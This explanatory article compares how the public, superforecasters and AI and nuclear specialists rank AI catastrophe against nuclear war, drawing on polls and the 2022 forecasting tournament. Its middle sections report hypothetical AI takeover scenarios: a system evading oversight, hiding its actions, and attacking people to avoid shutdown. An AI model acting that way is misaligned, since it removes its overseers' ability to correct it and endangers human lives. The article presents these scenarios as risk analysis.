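# Why communities rank AI catastrophe above or below nuclear war

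## What does it mean to rank one catastrophe above another?

Nuclear war and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are two ways humans could cause the deaths of a large share of humanity or all of it. Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945, while the worst fears about AI concern systems more capable than those now in use. Most of the public names nuclear war before AI as a likely cause of human extinction, but many forecasters and AI specialists put AI first.

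Communities rank AI catastrophe and nuclear war differently partly because they disagree about the facts and partly because they are answering different questions. A person who calls nuclear war "a bigger risk than AI" may mean that it is more likely, that it would kill more people, that it is more frightening, or that it should get the next dollar of public money. The phrase also doesn't specify how bad an event must be to count, or by what date it must happen.

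### Catastrophe, extinction and existential risk

Scholars have no agreed threshold for a global catastrophe. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of research on what could end humanity, cites two. One pair of authors would count any disaster that costs 10 million lives or 10 trillion dollars, while the Global Challenges Foundation requires the deaths of 10% of the world's population. With about eight billion people alive, the second definition requires a death toll eighty times as high as the first. The 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed between 1% and 5% of the people then living, meets the first definition but not the second.

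Forecasters need more precise definitions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies prediction, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people estimated the chances of various disasters. According to a post Hadshar wrote with the institute, the organisers defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The tournament also counted any fall in the population below 5,000 as extinction, so forecasters did not have to judge whether the last few survivors could recover.

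Those two definitions are further apart than they may seem. A war that killed five billion people would easily count as a catastrophe, but it would leave about three billion alive, which is 600,000 times the organisers' threshold for extinction.

"Existential risk" covers more than extinction. The term goes back to 2002, when Bostrom's *Existential Risks* distinguished terminal risks from endurable ones, which a population can recover from or find ways to cope with. The standard definition comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which says that an existential risk threatens either the early extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) gives examples in which people survive, such as a nuclear war after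 which advanced civilisation never returns, or a totalitarian regime that uses new technology to take permanent control of the world.

Greaves argues that human extinction need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view if other intelligent, sentient beings replaced humans, and she includes AI among the possible successors. Few people who tell a pollster that they fear extinction are likely to have that exception in mind. The wider definition still matters for the ranking, because an AI system that took control of the world without killing anyone would add to existential risk but not to extinction risk.

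### What an AI catastrophe and a nuclear war would involve

An AI catastrophe can come about through misuse or loss of control. In misuse, people stay in charge and do the harm themselves, for instance by fighting more destructive wars with AI or by using it to develop dangerous biology faster than anyone can govern the results. In loss of control, developers build a system that plans and acts on its own better than any human can, but its goals do not quite match theirs. The system might try to get around human oversight. It might then alter the environment on a large scale for its own purposes, and people would die because its goals gave no weight to their survival. ÓhÉigeartaigh regards loss of control as the most direct route to extinction, and adds that many research leaders think such an outcome highly unlikely.

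In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer describes a study he led at the RAND Corporation, a US policy research institute. His team asked whether an AI system could kill everyone and how hard that would be, leaving aside whether it would want to. The system would need to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that do the killing, persuade people to help while it hid its actions, and keep running after society had collapsed. The team judged that engineered pathogens or very potent greenhouse gases might suffice, though with immense difficulty. The condition that the system adopt extinction as an objective fits the loss-of-control story poorly, since in that story the deaths are a side effect of some other aim.

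"Nuclear war" covers an even wider range of events. The four scenarios in the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) range from a single detonation to larger exchanges. Limited use might mean a few weapons on a battlefield. A regional war, such as one between India and Pakistan, would involve many more. A full exchange would be between the United States and Russia, which together held about 11,100 of the world's roughly 12,500 warheads in 2023. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, even a "limited" war could cause damage well beyond the places hit, because food, water, power and finance depend so closely on one another.

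The largest projected death tolls from nuclear war come from nuclear winter. Smoke from burning cities and oilfields rises into the upper atmosphere and dims the sunlight for years. Harvests fail across much of the world, and people starve even in countries that no missile reached. One modelling team, cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh, estimated that more than two billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia. Another team expects much less soot and a milder outcome. Ross (2025) recounts in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that the US Congress authorised a study of the question in 2021. But the National Academies committee that carried it out did no modelling of its own and did not match particular wars to particular outcomes.

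This dispute affects the ranking. Explosions in populated areas could kill hundreds of millions of people, and environmental change and social breakdown perhaps ten times as many, according to CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the announcement of a Stanford lecture by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon. A full exchange without a nuclear winter might fall short of the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe, a tenth of humanity or about 800 million people, while the same exchange with a severe winter would far exceed it. Extinction is much less likely in either case. ÓhÉigeartaigh doubts that nuclear war would cause it directly, and the RAND team reached a similar view even for a war in which an AI system launched every warhead.

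That last case also shows that the two categories overlap. Tournament participants who thought AI could cause a catastrophe listed nuclear weapons among the possible means. If an AI system helped to start a nuclear war, one person might count the deaths as an AI catastrophe and another might count them as a nuclear one. The two could then rank the risks differently even if they expected the same future.

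### Likelihood, severity, concern and priority

Likelihood is how probable an event is, and severity is how much harm it would do. Concern is how much the event worries someone, and priority is how much effort should go into addressing it. People often treat these as one judgement, but an example with invented numbers shows why they should be kept separate.

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of happening this century | 4% | 1% |
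| Share of humanity killed if it happens | 10% | 100% |
| Expected loss, as a share of humanity | 0.4% | 1% |
| Fall in the chance if the world spends an extra billion dollars | 1 percentage point | 0.05 percentage points |
| Expected lives saved, as a share of humanity | 0.1% | 0.05% |

Suppose risk A is four times as likely as risk B, but B is ten times as severe. In a world of eight billion people, B has the greater expected loss (the chance multiplied by the loss), at 80 million lives against 32 million for A. But A is much easier to prevent in this example, so spending an extra billion dollars on it would save eight million expected lives, compared with four million if the money went to B. A person could therefore consistently rank A first by likelihood, B first by expected loss, and A first by the benefit of extra spending.

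All of these sums count only people alive today. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he considered the difference between the two wars far greater, because only the second prevents all future generations. Bostrom calculates that if a billion people could live on Earth at a time for another billion years, at least 10,000 trillion lives lie ahead. Anyone who accepts this reasoning will rank Risk B first in the example, however hard it is to prevent. Greaves points out that how bad extinction would be depends on disputed ethical questions, such as whether failing to bring future people into existence harms anybody.

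People can worry a lot about an event they think is improbable, or hardly care about one they expect. A survey that asks "How worried are you?" therefore measures something different from one that asks for a probability, and neither can replace a question about priorities.

Kestin and Soares (2026) asked about probability and priority separately in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They surveyed 89 people who attended a Harvard event about a book Soares co-wrote on the dangers of AI. Before the talk, 43% of them gave less than a 40% chance that future AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Yet 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. At least a third of respondents therefore thought the outcome less likely than not but still wanted the world to act on it, which is a reasonable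 combination of views. People who choose to attend such an event are unusual, so the percentages are weak evidence of what anyone else thinks.

### The communities whose rankings differ

Five communities matter for the comparison. National publics are the people pollsters sample to represent a country; most have no special knowledge of either risk and answer within seconds. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate short-term forecasts, mostly on political and economic questions. AI researchers know the technology, but few have studied how wars start or societies collapse. Nuclear specialists include scholars of strategy and arms control, as well as scientists who study the weapons' effects. Effective altruists belong to a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good, and many give heavy weight to risks that could end humanity.

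These communities overlap. The tournament compared superforecasters with domain experts, meaning specialists in AI, nuclear policy and other risks. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, according to a passage from the tournament's report that a reader quoted under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. A gap between the two groups may therefore reflect expertise, social circles, or both.

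### Where the probabilities come from

Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire because houses burn down every day, but there are no past human extinctions to count. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, estimation is also hard because some of the events are extremely rare, others have no precedent, and the most likely paths to extinction may combine several disasters in ways that are difficult to model. Researchers therefore fall back on expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probability estimates from selected people.

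Elicitation is more structured than simply asking around. The organiser fixes the wording, the threshold and the date so that everyone answers the same question. In the tournament, participants first made forecasts alone, then revised them in teams over several months and wrote out their reasons. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the tournament as a contest in persuasion as well as forecasting, with rewards for good arguments. Outcomes after 2030 would come too late to settle the prizes, so for those dates the organisers used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also predicted the other forecasters' answers and earned more the closer they came. The institute then reported each group's median, the estimate with half the group above it and half below, so that a few extreme answers would not distort the result.

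How much to trust such numbers depends partly on calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on a hundred different days and it rains on about thirty of them, the forecaster is well calibrated. If it rains on sixty, the forecasts were much too low. This test needs many forecasts with known outcomes, but human extinction can happen at most once, and nobody would be alive afterward to check the forecasts. The closest available substitute is a good record on short-run questions, and how well that skill carries over to forecasts that run to the end of the century is an open question.

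### The statement of May 2023

Academics had compared AI with nuclear war for years before the comparison became front-page news on 30 May 2023. That day the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement signed by hundreds of researchers and executives. The signatories declared that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such ...". The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organisers deliberately kept the text short. They wrote in a preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and that they wanted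 to open up discussion.

The sentence places AI "alongside" other problems that deserve the world's attention, without ranking it above or below them or giving any probabilities. Because it is about priority, a signatory could think nuclear war ten times as likely as an AI disaster, or a tenth as likely, and still sign honestly. The word "extinction" applies only to AI, so signatories did not have to believe that a nuclear war could kill everyone.

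The press release and news coverage left out much of that. The press release's headline put the risk from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", and Engadget's was *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war*. Pollsters then asked people whether they agreed with the sentence. Kestin and Soares report that 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed in a July 2023 YouGov poll, as did about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Respondents did not have to choose between AI and nuclear war, so those who agreed could have ranked either one higher.

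## How does the public rank AI and nuclear war?

In published polls from the United States and Britain between 2023 and 2025, more people named nuclear war than AI when asked about both risks, whatever the question format. The ratio was about ten to one in one format and less than three to two in another.

### Choosing from a list

The polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked people to choose up to three possible causes of human extinction from a list. When it asked 1,128 US adult citizens in August 2025, 55% chose nuclear war and 16% chose "robots / artificial intelligence" (YouGov, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Respondents also chose climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid or meteor (22%) more often than AI, and chose a volcano or tsunami (15%) about as often.

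A month later YouGov asked 1,101 Americans the same question in a survey about the Rapture, the belief that God will take the faithful up to heaven at the end of the world. YouGov's *The Rapture* (2025) reports 51% for nuclear war and 12% for AI, the same 39-point gap as before. AI ranked seventh, just behind a religious apocalypse. The published questionnaire begins with ten questions about religion and the end of the world, which may have influenced people's answers. But AI's four-point fall is also about as large as chance can produce between two samples of this size.

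Nuclear war was far ahead among both the youngest and oldest adults, and among supporters of both main parties. In August, 61% of adults under 30 chose nuclear war and 21% chose AI. Among people aged 65 or over, the figures were 56% and 11%.

There are two reasons to be careful with these numbers. First, respondents could choose only a limited number of causes, so the results show only the top of each person's ranking. Respondents in August chose about two causes each on average, so someone who considered AI the fourth most likely cause would probably not be counted in AI's 16%, even if they thought the danger very real. Second, YouGov asked about extinction, and it's unclear how literally people took the word. Respondents who picked nuclear war may disagree with the researchers who doubt that it would kill everyone, or they may have taken "extinction" to mean the worst disaster they could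 imagine.

In April 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 US adults, recruited through an online pool, to pick the single most likely cause of extinction. After adjusting the results to match the US population, Rethink Priorities (2023) estimated that 42% of Americans would pick nuclear war and 4% would pick AI. AI ranked last of the five specific causes offered, behind a pandemic at 8%.

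### Rating each risk separately

In the same month, YouGov asked 1,000 US adult citizens about nine possible causes of extinction one at a time, so respondents didn't have to choose between them. It found that 66% were very or somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, compared with 46% for AI. It also found that 70% considered nuclear weapons at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, while 44% said the same of AI.

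Of the nine causes, AI ranked fifth for concern but only seventh for likelihood. Concern and perceived likelihood can differ widely. For example, 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to end humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. Presumably many believers expect God to end the world and don't regard that as bad.

Separate ratings also show that some groups are almost equally concerned about the two risks. Among adults under 30, 60% were concerned about AI ending humanity, twice the share among people aged 65 or over, while concern about nuclear weapons hardly varied with age. Among people who used AI tools somewhat or very often, 63% were concerned about AI and 70% about nuclear weapons. Among those who never used the tools, 37% were concerned about AI and 69% about nuclear weapons. Frequent users may be younger, so it's hard to know how much of this difference comes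 from using the tools.

Question order mattered less than YouGov's critics had suspected. A few days earlier, YouGov had asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". That question directly followed one mentioning "profound risks to society and humanity", and some readers objected that this would frighten people into agreeing. In the second poll, YouGov moved that material later, added the other eight causes, and asked the concern question only of people who did not consider the outcome impossible. The share concerned about AI was 46% in both polls.

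Naming a cause, however, does seem to raise concern. Before the second poll mentioned any particular danger, 43% of respondents were concerned about the human race ending for any reason. That is lower than the figure for AI alone and far lower than the one for nuclear weapons, although anyone who fears that a specific cause will end humanity should also fear the end of humanity. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a detailed possibility more probable than the broader one that contains it. In a separate survey, YouGov found 41% of Americans concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. Nuclear weapons and AI are both technologies, so consistent respondents would have been at least as concerned about technology in general as about either one.

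So the 66% and the 46% probably both overstate how much people worry about extinction without being prompted. The comparison between them is more reliable than either figure, because YouGov named both dangers to the same people in the same way.

The word "concerned" is another problem because, as Rethink Priorities pointed out, respondents could be using it to report likelihood, severity, anxiety or some mixture of these. Its own survey asked about these separately, and estimated that 72% of Americans worried only a little or not at all in daily life about the negative effects of AI, while fewer than 10% worried a lot. The survey did not ask about daily worry over nuclear war, so the answers cannot rank the two, but they suggest that "somewhat concerned" can describe a fairly mild feeling. Voters' priorities also suggest mild concern. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity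 and don't care*, reports that 27% of voters think AI extinction likely but only 6% list AI among their top two issues.

Answers also depend on the time frame in the question. Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% of Americans thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty. YouGov set no time limit, and 44% of respondents called it "somewhat" or "very" likely. The scales differed slightly, but people can easily agree that something might happen when they can consider the distant future.

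### Naming risks without a list

In *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked 1,452 British adults what was most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. Respondents wrote their answers in three blank spaces, because a list can remind people of dangers they would not have thought of themselves. A language model sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers checked the sorting by hand. After weighting the sample to match the British population, they estimated that 58% would name climate change, 42% nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% a pandemic and 9% AI.

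Climate change came first here, unlike in the American polls, partly because of how the answers were sorted. Answers such as "war" or "world war" went into their own category, even though many of the people who wrote them must have had nuclear weapons in mind. When Elsey and Moss combined all kinds of war with weapons of mass destruction, the total was 75%, which was eight times the figure for AI and ahead of the 65% for climate change and other environmental problems together.

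In 2023, a year before Elsey and Moss's survey, YouGov had offered Britons its usual list. Nuclear war got 55%, down from 61% soon after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and AI got 17%. AI's share was only about half as large in Elsey and Moss's survey, which gave no list, even though nine in ten of its respondents filled all three spaces and YouGov's had mostly chosen about two causes. More answers per person should raise every percentage, and climate change did rise, from 38% to 58%.

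Elsey and Moss suggest two explanations, which they call speculative. People may find extinction by AI plausible once somebody mentions it but not think of it unprompted. Or they may think of it but not mention it because they don't want to look silly, a worry that disappears when the poll already lists AI as an option.

Rethink Priorities gathered some evidence on the second explanation in its 2023 survey of Americans. It asked respondents what share of the population would consider AI extinction at least moderately likely within ten years, assuming that people who hide an embarrassing opinion will still report honestly what they think others believe. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, while 9% said they held the view themselves. Some respondents may have hidden their view, or people may overestimate how worried others are, and Rethink Priorities could not tell the two apart.

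### How the format changes the gap

The table compares the results. Its last column divides the nuclear figure by the AI figure because the gap in percentage points hides how much the formats differ.

| Poll | What respondents did | Nuclear | AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, US, April 2023 | Picked one cause | 42% | 4% | about 10 |
| Elsey and Moss, Britain, 2024 | Wrote down three causes | 42% | 9% | 4.7 |
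| YouGov, US, September 2025 | Picked up to three causes | 51% | 12% | 4.3 |
| YouGov, US, August 2025 | Picked up to three causes | 55% | 16% | 3.4 |
| YouGov, Britain, 2023 | Picked up to three causes | 55% | 17% | 3.2 |
| YouGov, US, April 2023 | Rated the likelihood of each cause | 70% | 44% | 1.6 |
| YouGov, US, April 2023 | Rated their concern about each cause | 66% | 46% | 1.4 |

The two American polls of April 2023 are the most useful pair to compare, because they were taken within about two weeks of each other and opinion can't have changed much between them. In one, 4% of Americans chose AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, while in the other 44% said it was at least somewhat likely to end humanity. These figures are compatible. Suppose everyone in a country gave nuclear war a 10% chance of ending humanity and AI a 9% chance. They would all choose nuclear war if asked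 to pick one cause, but would give both the same rating if asked whether each was likely or unlikely.

Real opinions vary more than in this example, but it shows why the ratio shrinks down the table. Questions that ask people to pick one cause count only first choices, so they miss everyone who ranks a risk second or third. Ratings count everyone who puts a risk above a threshold, such as "somewhat likely", no matter how far above. Someone who is terrified of nuclear war and mildly uneasy about AI therefore adds one to both totals.

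Neither format shows how likely people think either event is. An earlier Rethink Priorities survey, which Elsey and Moss cite, asked Americans how likely AI was to cause extinction by 2100. The median answer was around 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. So the public can rate the danger as high even when hardly anyone names AI first. But the survey had no matching question about nuclear war, so it can't show which of the two people consider more likely.

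The list and single-choice questions are the better evidence of which risk the public puts first, and nuclear war ranks far ahead of AI in them. They are poor evidence that the public dismisses AI, because the 4% counts only the Americans who put AI first and leaves out those who take it seriously but rank another risk higher.

### Beyond the United States and Britain

Few comparable figures exist for other countries. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that campaigns on these dangers, asked American and Dutch respondents to name the top three possible causes of extinction by 2100 in their own words. Elsey and Moss report that about 7% of the Americans and 11% of the Dutch included AI. These figures are close to the British 9%, which suggests that Britain is not unusual, at least among rich Western countries.

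A much larger survey covered more of the world but used a broader question. GZERO Media (2026) reported in June that the research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Japan, Nigeria and Poland. Just over a third put the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalries. Those respondents could have been thinking about their jobs, their children's schooling or the end of the world, so the result is not evidence that Indians or Nigerians fear AI more than nuclear war.

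### The polls of 2026

In American polls from the autumn of 2026, concern about AI looks high enough to reverse the earlier ranking of AI and nuclear war. On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of US adults were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

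That 73% doesn't show that AI has overtaken nuclear weapons, which concerned 66% in 2023, because the two polls asked different questions. Quinnipiac asked about AI that "could potentially threaten" human survival, while YouGov asked about the end of the human race, and a person can believe the first is possible without expecting the second. The polls were also more than three years apart, and Quinnipiac was examining attitudes to AI, so it has no matching answer about nuclear weapons.

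YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned in 2026, compared with 42% and 45% when YouGov asked the same question in 2023. Even the liberals' 2026 figure is well below the 73% that Quinnipiac found among all adults, which suggests that question wording matters a good deal. Timing may also explain part of the difference, since Quinnipiac's poll followed a run of public warnings about rogue AI agents.

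Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Human misuse was the greater worry for 52%, and autonomous agents for 33%. Expert discussion of extinction, by contrast, focuses mostly on loss of control. Some misuse could involve nuclear weapons, which makes it harder to compare worry about AI with worry about nuclear war.

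Politico's September poll of more than 2,000 adults has the same limitation. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that about two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) gives the figure as 63%. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none, while 17% were "almost certain" that AI could destroy humanity. In 2023, 22% thought AI extinction moderately likely within fifty years. Part of this large apparent increase may well be real, but it is easier to accept that AI "could destroy" humanity than to predict that it will do so within a set period.

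Polls about nuclear weapons alone also find high levels of concern. Yeni Şafak's *Nearly half of Americans fear nuclear war within next decade* (2025) reports a YouGov survey in which 46% of Americans thought their country was likely to be involved in a nuclear war within ten years. In July 2026, 85% told YouGov (2026) they were concerned about North Korea possessing nuclear weapons, and 82% were concerned about Iran. That 85% exceeds Quinnipiac's 73% for AI, but this comparison can't establish a ranking either, because people can worry about North Korea's weapons without expecting human extinction.

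The Chapman University fear survey, released in October, covers both AI and war. Every year Chapman asks Americans how afraid they are of dozens of things and ranks the answers. In the 2026 edition, AI harming the political process ranked third, behind corrupt government officials and another world war, and AI hurting the economy ranked seventh, according to Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026). Some coverage presented these specific fears as a general fear of AI. Tangermann (2026), in *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI*, stressed that fear of AI outranked fear of a loved one falling seriously ill or dying.

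The AI items that Marketplace describes cover politics, the economy, the environment, jobs and personal relationships, but not extinction. Someone who fears fake videos in an election campaign may not think about AI killing people. Of the items near the top of the list, world war comes closest to a global catastrophe, and it ranked above every AI item.

Changes to the questionnaire also help explain why AI entered Chapman's top ten in 2026. Chapman University's *The Complete List of Fears 2025* (2025) has only one item that names AI, the fear that it will replace people in the workforce. That fear ranked 17th, with 49.2% of respondents afraid or very afraid. Popular Science's *What Americans fear most in 2025* (2025) gives the sample size as 1,015 adults. The 2025 list did not include the fear of AI harming politics, so that item's third place in 2026 cannot show a rise. The jobs item appeared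 in both years, but Marketplace reports only that it was in the top 25 in 2026, without giving its exact rank.

Chapman has no single item for nuclear war to compare with these. Its 2025 list has separate items for Russia (53.7%), North Korea (49.8%) and Iran (48.0%) using nuclear weapons, as well as one for the United States entering another world war (55.3%). Someone who fears nuclear war regardless of who starts it has no obvious place to record that fear.

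Marketplace also reports that people who use AI a lot worry about it less, but in YouGov's 2023 poll, frequent users worried more. Many more people have started using AI since then, and the newcomers may be more relaxed than the early enthusiasts were. Daily use may also ease fears about AI's effects on politics and work without doing much to ease fears of extinction. The published figures don't show whether either explanation is right, but they are another reason not to treat Chapman's AI items as a measure of extinction fears.

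YouGov's September 2025 poll appears to be the last published survey that asked people to choose between nuclear war and AI as causes of extinction. No 2026 poll seems to have repeated that question or asked which is the greater threat. Nuclear war probably still leads when people choose from a list, because AI would have had to more than triple its share to catch up, even if nuclear war's share had not grown. The order is much less certain when people rate each risk separately. In 2023, concern about AI was 20 points lower than concern about nuclear war. It has since risen by 19 points among liberals, but not among conservatives.

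## How do forecasters and specialists rank them?

How forecasters rank AI and nuclear war depends on the severity of the event and how far ahead they look. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, superforecasters thought nuclear war more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, but AI more likely than nuclear war to cause human extinction. For both outcomes, specialists in each field gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters did, and the specialists' probabilities were higher for AI than for nuclear war.

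### How the tournament worked

The organisers wanted people who had studied existential risks, formally or informally, and who could spend at least three hours a week forecasting for 12 to 16 weeks, according to their recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*. About 500 people applied. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, described the rest of the process in an interview that Rodriguez and Harris (2024) published as *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Research assistants reviewed the applications to decide who counted as an expert and in which field. The final 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The organisers recruited most heavily in the fields with the most questions, including AI. Thirty AI experts answered the question about an AI catastrophe, but only 13 nuclear experts answered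 the one about a nuclear catastrophe. Karger said the experts were people who wanted to take part, and that nobody should treat them as a random sample of their professions.

Forecasting ran from June to October 2022 in four stages. First, participants made individual forecasts without seeing anyone else's. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts in separate teams, mixing experts from various fields, and asked them to revise their forecasts. In the third stage, they merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts could argue with each other and revise again. Finally, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own once more. Participants wrote more than five million words explaining their reasoning throughout the process, and each team wrote a rationale summarising its main arguments.

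Every participant estimated the chances of catastrophe and extinction from each source by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The nuclear questions covered weapons used by terrorists as well as states, and included deaths from nuclear winter as well as from the explosions. Participants also answered some of 45 shorter-term questions, such as how much the most expensive AI training run would cost.

The organisers set money aside to reward accurate answers to the questions that would resolve by 2024 or 2030. For later dates they relied on reciprocal scoring, in which people predict other forecasters' answers. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, had tested this method on questions with known answers. People randomly assigned to it were as accurate as people rewarded for predicting the outcomes themselves, and both groups beat a control group. The questions were short-run, so the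 test can't show that the method works for the year 2100. Karger also said that the published results rest mainly on a separate question, in which participants gave their own view of each long-run risk and earned nothing for accuracy.

### The medians

The figures below come from two posts on the tournament, one on AI by Hadshar and one on nuclear weapons by the Forecasting Research Institute. Each figure is a group's median estimate at the end of the last stage.

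| Median probability by 2100 | Nuclear catastrophe | AI catastrophe | Nuclear extinction | AI extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 4% | 2.13% | 0.074% | 0.38% |
| Experts in the risk concerned | 8% | 12% | 0.55% | 3% |

Superforecasters considered a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but they considered AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. The experts considered AI one and a half times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe and more than five times as likely to cause extinction.

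In the experts' row, nuclear experts supplied the nuclear figures and AI experts the AI figures, so it doesn't show how either group would rank the two risks. The institute also reports nuclear risk estimates from 45 experts in other fields, which are a reasonable substitute for the AI experts' views because AI experts probably made up most of that group. The median estimates were 8% for catastrophe and 0.19% for extinction. If the AI experts' own answers were similar, they considered AI more likely than nuclear weapons to cause either outcome, and about sixteen times as likely to cause extinction. Hadshar gives no figure for nuclear experts' views on AI, so their ranking is unknown.

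A group's medians can also rank the risks differently from most of its members. Suppose three forecasters put nuclear war at 1%, 4% and 9%, and AI at 2%, 5% and 1%, respectively. The median is 4% for nuclear war and 2% for AI, even though two of the three forecasters rated AI higher. The tournament medians show the typical answer to each question, but not necessarily the order most participants would have chosen.

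The order also changes with the date. Here are the superforecasters' medians for all three years.

| Superforecasters' median | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| AI catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Nuclear extinction | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| AI extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was fifty times as likely as an AI catastrophe by 2030. They also thought nuclear extinction was ten times as likely as AI extinction by then, and rated AI extinction more likely only over longer horizons. The experts' figures also changed order. AI experts gave an AI catastrophe a 0.35% chance by 2030, while nuclear experts gave a nuclear catastrophe a 1% chance. By 2050, those figures were 5% and 3.4%.

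This makes sense because in 2022 governments already had the warheads for a nuclear catastrophe, whereas an AI catastrophe would probably need systems that nobody had yet built. Participants made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 2030 figures for AI therefore reflect what informed people expected before the rapid progress of the next four years, and are a poor guide to what they would say now.

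### Why superforecasters reverse the order

Almost any event that left fewer than 5,000 people alive would also count as a catastrophe, so dividing the extinction figure by the catastrophe figure gives a rough idea of how often forecasters expected a catastrophe to go that far. For superforecasters, the result is about one in 54 for nuclear catastrophes and one in six for AI catastrophes. For the experts, it is about one in 15 and one in four, respectively. Dividing one median by another is imprecise, but these gaps are too large for that to matter much.

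The teams had several reasons to think people would survive a nuclear war. A war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and nobody would have reason to target the Arctic tundra or isolated Pacific islands. Many forecasters thought killing even a tenth of humanity would be hard, because it would take either a large number of weapons aimed at cities or a severe nuclear winter. Some ruled out terrorists as a cause of catastrophe because a terrorist group could not plausibly get hundreds of weapons. Once the belligerents in a nuclear war have fired their missiles and lost their factories, they also tend to have little ability to pursue the survivors and no obvious wish to do so.

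An AI system that was trying to gain or keep control might keep causing deaths. Hadshar summarises arguments that such a system might attack people to stop them from shutting it down, or use up resources they need to live. It might also cool the planet or otherwise alter it to suit its operations, in which case living on a remote island would offer little protection. Several AI systems might also fight each other for resources and kill people in the process.

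Other forecasters doubted that an AI system would kill everyone. They argued that millions of people live in very remote places, and that an AI system would gain little from using resources to hunt them down. Humans would also defend themselves, and AI might help them. Superforecasters seem to have given these objections a lot of weight, since their medians imply that about five in six AI catastrophes would leave more than 5,000 people alive. They still ranked AI first for extinction because they thought humanity was less likely to survive an AI catastrophe than a nuclear war.

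The same reversal appears in a 2008 survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who asked people at a conference on global catastrophic risks for their estimates up to 2100. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that nuclear wars would kill a billion people and a 5% chance that superintelligent AI would do so. For extinction, the figures were 1% for nuclear war and 5% for AI. The two AI figures are the same, as if respondents thought that an AI system able to kill a billion people would go on to kill everyone. The tournament's organisers gave participants a list of earlier estimates, and participants may have taken some of their ideas about the two risks from this survey, so it isn't fully independent support for the tournament's result.

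### What the teams disagreed about

Forecasters disagreed about which base rate to use for nuclear war. A base rate is how often something has happened in the past, and forecasters commonly start with it and adjust for present conditions. Most participants put the base rate of nuclear catastrophe at zero, because the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than a tenth of humanity. Others counted any hostile use of nuclear weapons, which gave one or two events in 77 years. A few excluded those bombings because they considered the Second World War exceptional. One team observed that such choices could change the final estimate by a factor of ten or more.

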